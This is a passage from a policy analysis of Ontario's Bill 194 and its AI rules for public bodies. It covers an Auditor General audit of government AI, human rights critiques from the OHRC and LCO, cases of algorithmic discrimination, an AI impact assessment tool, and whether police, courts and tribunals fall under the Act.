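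The Auditor General of Ontario, another independent office, conducted the first detailed outside review of whether the government follows its own AI rules. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), released on 12 May, covered January to November 2025, the Directive's first year. It is directly relevant to the warning about vendors' assurances.

One of the systems was the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to confirm people's identity before they use government services online. The Directive requires AI systems to be trained and tested on representative data. The vendor's 2022 test had only 214 participants, which the vendor acknowledged in its report was too few. A 2023 test of the system's defences against impostors covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report and had no plan for better testing.

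The auditors found similar problems with AI scribes, which turn conversations between patients and health professionals into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 vendors after giving each the same two simulated recordings. Twelve of the systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score and controls on bias for 2%, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. None of these criteria had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they limit bias but did not ask for test results.

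The auditors also found that the ministry had not decided who would track AI projects after approval, or how. The Directive requires ministries to keep monitoring their AI systems, so this is a serious weakness in an oversight process that depends on the government checking itself.

The Auditor General can only recommend changes, but the ministry accepted every recommendation addressed to it, and Supply Ontario accepted four of its five in full and the other in part. The ministry has since reported that it blocked high-risk AI websites and introduced the identity service in phases, with more diverse testing and an in-person alternative. The auditors have not yet checked these claims and plan to do so in a follow-up after two years. An audit like this can uncover problems that no individual would notice, but it cannot take up a patient's complaint or stop a faulty system in the meantime.

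In October 2026, Canada's privacy regulators adopted a resolution on AI in health that asks governments to base legislation on the same six principles. The resolution does not bind Ontario, where government members voted down an amendment containing the IPC's version of those principles two years earlier.

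## Human rights safeguards and the systems left out

The preamble to Bill 194 mentions privacy but not human rights. The OHRC and the LCO both asked the government to correct this, but the legislature left the wording unchanged. The enacted preamble states the government's belief that public bodies should use AI in a "responsible, transparent, accountable and secure manner" that benefits Ontarians "while protecting privacy". The OHRC wanted this clause to refer to rights under Ontario's Human Rights Code and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The LCO's version added human rights and procedural fairness, and changed "should" to "must".

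An obvious objection is that the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA) doesn't need its own human rights safeguards, because Ontario's Human Rights Code already binds every ministry, city and hospital in the province and prevails over EDSTA if the two conflict. A public body that discriminates by using software breaks the law regardless of what EDSTA's preamble contains.

The LCO did not accept that other laws were enough to protect human rights. Its earlier reports had found many gaps in existing statutes and case law. The OHRC pointed to Ontario's 2019 policing law, which lists the protection of Charter and Code rights among its principles even though the police already had to respect both. The same reasoning would also have kept privacy out of the preamble, since FIPPA and MFIPPA already protected it, but the government included it.

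The preamble's wording matters less than either side implies. A preamble has no legal force, as the IPC had warned, and this one belongs to Bill 194 as a whole. EDSTA itself has no preamble and mentions privacy only in the titles of other statutes.

The critics' better argument is that the Code is usually enforced after the harm, when somebody who suspects discrimination applies to the Human Rights Tribunal. The OHRC wanted public bodies to look for discrimination beforehand, so it asked the legislature to require an assessment of Charter and Code rights as part of risk management under section 5(4). Bill 194's FIPPA amendments require an advance assessment for privacy, but the bill doesn't require one for discrimination. The Directive contains a human rights principle, but it applies only to ministries and provincial agencies.

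### Why equal treatment can still discriminate

A rule that all staff must work on Saturdays treats everyone alike, but it shuts out people whose religion forbids work on that day. Canadian lawyers call this adverse-impact discrimination, and it does not have to be intentional. It follows from substantive equality, the principle that the law should consider how a rule affects people in their actual circumstances, not only whether the rule is the same for all. Under section 11 of the Code, a neutral requirement can violate the rights of a protected group unless the organisation shows that it is reasonable and genuine, and that accommodating the group would cause undue hardship.

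Software can discriminate in the same way, and its consistency makes the problem harder to notice. The OHRC's main health example comes from a 2019 study in *Science*. The study examined risk scores that US hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Need is difficult to measure directly, so the software predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

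Suppose two patients are equally ill. Last year the health system spent $10,000 on the first, who is White, and $6,000 on the second, who is Black and had more trouble getting care. The software predicts similar costs for next year, so it gives the second patient a lower score. If the extra care goes to everyone with predicted costs above $8,000, only the first patient gets it, and the second would have to become much sicker to qualify.

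The software in this example does not need data on race, so deleting that data would not fix it. Its predictions may be accurate, since the second patient probably will cost less. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. A hospital that tested only whether the software predicted costs correctly would find nothing wrong. To find and fix the problem, the hospital would have to compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score are, then have the software predict illness instead of cost.

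### The OHRC's other cases

Most of the OHRC's evidence comes from outside Ontario. The Danish government, for example, used an AI system to look for welfare fraud. The OHRC, relying on a 2023 article in *Wired*, reports that about 8% of some 50,000 investigations led to a penalty. The other roughly 46,000 did not, and the authorities suspended people's benefits while they investigated.

The 8% figure is good evidence that the system put many people through fruitless investigations, but it does not show discrimination. That would require evidence that some groups faced more of these investigations than others. The OHRC's stronger evidence is a finding, which it attributes to Denmark's human rights and privacy authorities, that the system raised people's risk scores because of attributes such as race, family status and disability. This is more direct discrimination than in the hospital case.

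The Dutch child-benefit scandal did much more damage. Citing *The Guardian*, the OHRC wrote that the tax authority wrongly investigated 20,000 families for fraud and made about 10,000 of them repay tens of thousands of euros. An algorithm had singled out people for their ethnicity or dual nationality. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. In its November 2024 statement to the committee, the OHRC quoted another account, in which the debts pushed "tens of thousands" of families into poverty and authorities took more than a thousand children into foster care. The two accounts differ on the number of victims. The algorithm's share of the harm is also hard to separate from that of the officials who demanded the money.

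Only one of the cases involves software that an Ontario public body used. The Peel District School Board, west of Toronto, used an AI system to screen applicants for teaching jobs. Reviewers appointed by the province reported in 2020 that the system chose people who resembled earlier successful hires, so it could repeat old preferences even without being given an applicant's race. The reviewers said only that it "may" have screened out qualified racialized candidates, and the OHRC did not estimate how many.

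The OHRC warns that software for scoring families' risk of neglect could worsen existing problems in Ontario's child welfare system. Agencies in the United States use such software, which draws on data such as disability, poverty rates and family size. Ontario's system already has too many Indigenous and racialized children in it, and the OHRC had found that the system's existing assessment tools, together with workers' biases, could lead to wrong judgments of risk.

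These cases show that governments make this kind of mistake, but they are little evidence of how often it happens in Ontario. Without a complete public list of AI systems, nobody can tell whether the province has few such cases or has failed to find them.

### Explanations and a fair procedure

People can contest a decision only if they know how it was made, so the OHRC wanted explanations of both a system's overall logic and its individual decisions. In its example, a child welfare worker who receives a risk score for a family needs to know which variables the system used and how they affected that score. A parent who learns only that the software considered "household information" cannot tell whether her disability counted against her.

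The OHRC accepted leaving the details to regulations, provided the Act required them. Before using a system, a public body would need a way to retrieve the information a human reviewer needs, or to let a person redo the task by hand and compare the results. People could ask how the system had used their data, including data on attributes such as race. The public body would have to keep the records long enough for people to use them.

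People have one year from the alleged discrimination to apply to the Human Rights Tribunal. The Government of Ontario's *R.R.O. 1990, Regulation 460* (1990), made under FIPPA, generally requires institutions to keep personal information for at least one year after using it. Both periods can end on the same day, so an agency could lawfully delete the data before it hears about a complaint. The retention rule also covers only personal information, not the software that used it. If the agency has replaced the software by then, nobody may be able to reproduce the decision.

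The OHRC did not discuss how these requirements would rule out some of the most capable software. Developers often cannot trace why a large neural network gave a particular answer, so a public body might have to use a simpler system, or none, for decisions about individuals, though that may be the right choice for child protection.

The LCO approached the problem through administrative law, the rules courts use to control government decisions. When a decision affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, the government owes that person a fair procedure: notice of the case they have to meet, a chance to respond in writing or at a hearing, a decision-maker with an open mind, and reasons for the decision.

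Software can undermine each of these. For example, a city might use a fraud-scoring tool to decide whose social assistance to investigate. A letter telling a recipient that her file is "under review" doesn't tell her what she needs to respond to. If she knew that the tool had treated two bank deposits as undeclared wages, she could show that they were a loan from her sister. A caseworker who suspends payments after every high score is not keeping an open mind, and giving the recipient her score does not give her a reason for the decision.

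Courts already enforce this duty. Section 13 of EDSTA would not stop the recipient from asking a court to set aside the suspension as unfair, because she would rely on administrative law, not EDSTA. The LCO also asked public bodies to build notice and reasons into a system from the start, as the federal government tries to do with its directive on automated decisions and the accompanying questionnaire. This seems sensible, since most people on social assistance are unlikely to take a city to court.

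### The limits of weighing rights as risks

The LCO supported stricter rules for riskier AI systems, but it did not want public bodies to treat a rights violation as one more risk to balance. Risk management encourages organisations to weigh possible harm against efficiency. The LCO argued that human rights take priority over such interests "with rare exception", and that a system outside the high-risk category can still violate those rights.

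For example, a city might use AI to block bots from its website for booking swimming lessons. If the software mistakes screen readers for bots, it will block many blind residents. Each booking is a small matter, so the system would probably count as low risk. It could still discriminate, and saving staff time would not be a defence by itself.

The LCO put the point too strongly. The Charter permits reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them, and under the Code an organisation can point to cost when it argues undue hardship. But the organisation has to prove its case, and showing that the benefits outweigh the harm is not enough.

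The LCO's own draft amendments included risk to human rights among the factors for setting risk categories. This does not contradict its argument as long as the category decides only how closely to examine a system. The draft dealt with lawfulness separately, by requiring public bodies to give an assurance that they were complying with their other legal obligations.

### The human rights impact assessment

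On 6 November 2024, eight days before the committee hearings on Bill 194, the LCO and the OHRC launched a tool for examining systems in this way. They called it the first such assessment based on Canadian human rights law (Ontario Human Rights Commission, *OHRC and LCO release new tool to help organizations assess AI technologies*, 2024).

The tool is a set of structured questions that public bodies and private companies can both use. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* describes the process as circular:

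1. The organisation forms a team with expertise in technology, law, human rights, business strategy and community advocacy.
2. The team works through the questions to find out how the system could discriminate.
3. It takes steps to reduce the problems, such as consultation or techniques for removing bias.
4. It assesses the system again, and repeats the process during the system's life.

The LCO wanted the third step to have stricter requirements when the assessment revealed more serious problems, and it recommended that the province use the tool as a guide for setting those requirements.

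At Peel, such a team could have asked what data the hiring software was learning from. It could then have compared how often the software rejected applicants of different races, changed the selection criteria and repeated the comparison. These comparisons require data on race, which organisations often lack. The OHRC found that Ontario's schools and school boards collect too little demographic data and collect it inconsistently, so a board might be unable to run the same test on software that makes predictions about its students.

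The tool also has no legal force. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) warns that it is not legal advice and cannot definitively determine whether a system violates human rights law. Organisations assess themselves, and can stop at the second step or ignore what they find. The LCO asked the province to adopt the tool as part of Bill 194 and the Trustworthy AI Framework, but the bill passed without it. The LCO's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* (2025) notes that Canadian law does not yet specifically require AI impact assessments. It suggests that EDSTA's duty to develop an accountability framework could lead to such a requirement in Ontario, but that would take a regulation.

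There is little evidence so far that the tool is being used. The University of Waterloo's *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators* (2025) adapts it for teaching staff and includes a question about alternatives, including ones without AI. AMCTO's *Human Rights AI Assessment Tool*, a web page from an association of Ontario municipal officials, recommends the original to municipalities. These documents show interest in the tool, but they don't show that any public body has completed an assessment or changed a system because of one.

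*Ontario Bill 194* (Tessono, Gibson and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from the Dais think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, proposed a different use for this kind of tool, in which the Act would require the government to test its own AI regulations against a human rights assessment. This would catch a badly designed rule before thousands of organisations followed it, although each organisation would still have to check its own software.

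### Police, courts and tribunals

The LCO told the committee that Bill 194 left out the riskiest government uses of AI, such as facial recognition, predictive policing and software that helps decide on bail. It argued that EDSTA takes its list of organisations from FIPPA and MFIPPA, and that neither statute's definition of "institution" includes police services, courts or tribunals. This is correct for courts but mostly wrong for police services and tribunals.

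| Body | Within EDSTA's definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal police | Yes | MFIPPA lists police service boards |
| Ontario Provincial Police | Yes | It is part of a ministry, and FIPPA covers ministries |
| Tribunals such as the Landlord and Tenant Board | Yes | A regulation under FIPPA designates them |
| Courts | No | Neither statute covers them |
| Social assistance offices | Yes | Municipalities, district boards and a ministry run them |

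The Government of Ontario's *Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990) names police service boards in its definition of an institution. An archived version of the Government of Ontario's *Directory of Institutions* describes police services themselves as covered, which counts against a reply the LCO could make, that a board is not the same as the police service it oversees. Tessono and colleagues had also listed police service boards among the organisations under Bill 194 five months before the LCO's submission.

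Tribunals are easier to miss because the main definition in the Government of Ontario's *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990) does not name them. However, the definition includes any body that a regulation designates, and Regulation 460 designates the Human Rights Tribunal, the Social Benefits Tribunal and the Ontario Parole Board, among many others. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order PO-4475* (2024) applied the statute on this basis and required the Landlord and Tenant Board to release data from its hearings.

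Courts are outside the definition. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order PO-4419* (2023), which concerned a request for judges' travel costs, confirmed that the Ontario Court of Justice is not an institution under FIPPA. Whether EDSTA could cover an AI system would therefore depend on who uses it. Crown prosecutors work for the Ministry of the Attorney General, so EDSTA could cover software they use to argue against bail, but not the same software when the judge uses it.

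The LCO wanted to add courts to the definition, but its draft did not deal with judicial independence. Under that draft, the cabinet could have made rules on how judges use AI, even though the government is often a party to the cases they decide. The courts could write their own rules instead, but these would not be part of EDSTA.

Police and tribunals face the same obstacle as hospitals and cities, since no regulation names any organisation or use for the purposes of the AI sections. The cabinet could apply section 5 to police facial recognition by regulation, without new legislation, but the legislature would probably have to change the definition to include the courts.

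Privacy law will also soon cover local police more fully. In 2026 the legislature amended MFIPPA, which now has sections on privacy breaches, whistleblowing and the commissioner's reviews of how institutions handle personal information. A definition that the reviews depend on takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes will reduce the gap between the IPC's powers over provincial bodies and its powers over local ones.

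The OHRC made a more careful complaint than the LCO. It said that police and social assistance were missing from the areas the government had chosen to focus on (schools, children's aid societies and hospitals), not that they were outside the bill. It was especially worried about software that predicts where crime will happen. If police have patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will have recorded more crime there. The software then sends more officers to the same streets, where they record still more.

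The first regulations give this worry some support. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* web page lists the organisations covered by the 2026 cyber security rules, and the list does not include police services or the municipalities that administer social assistance. The cabinet could choose a different list for AI, but the OHRC had asked the legislature not to leave that choice open.
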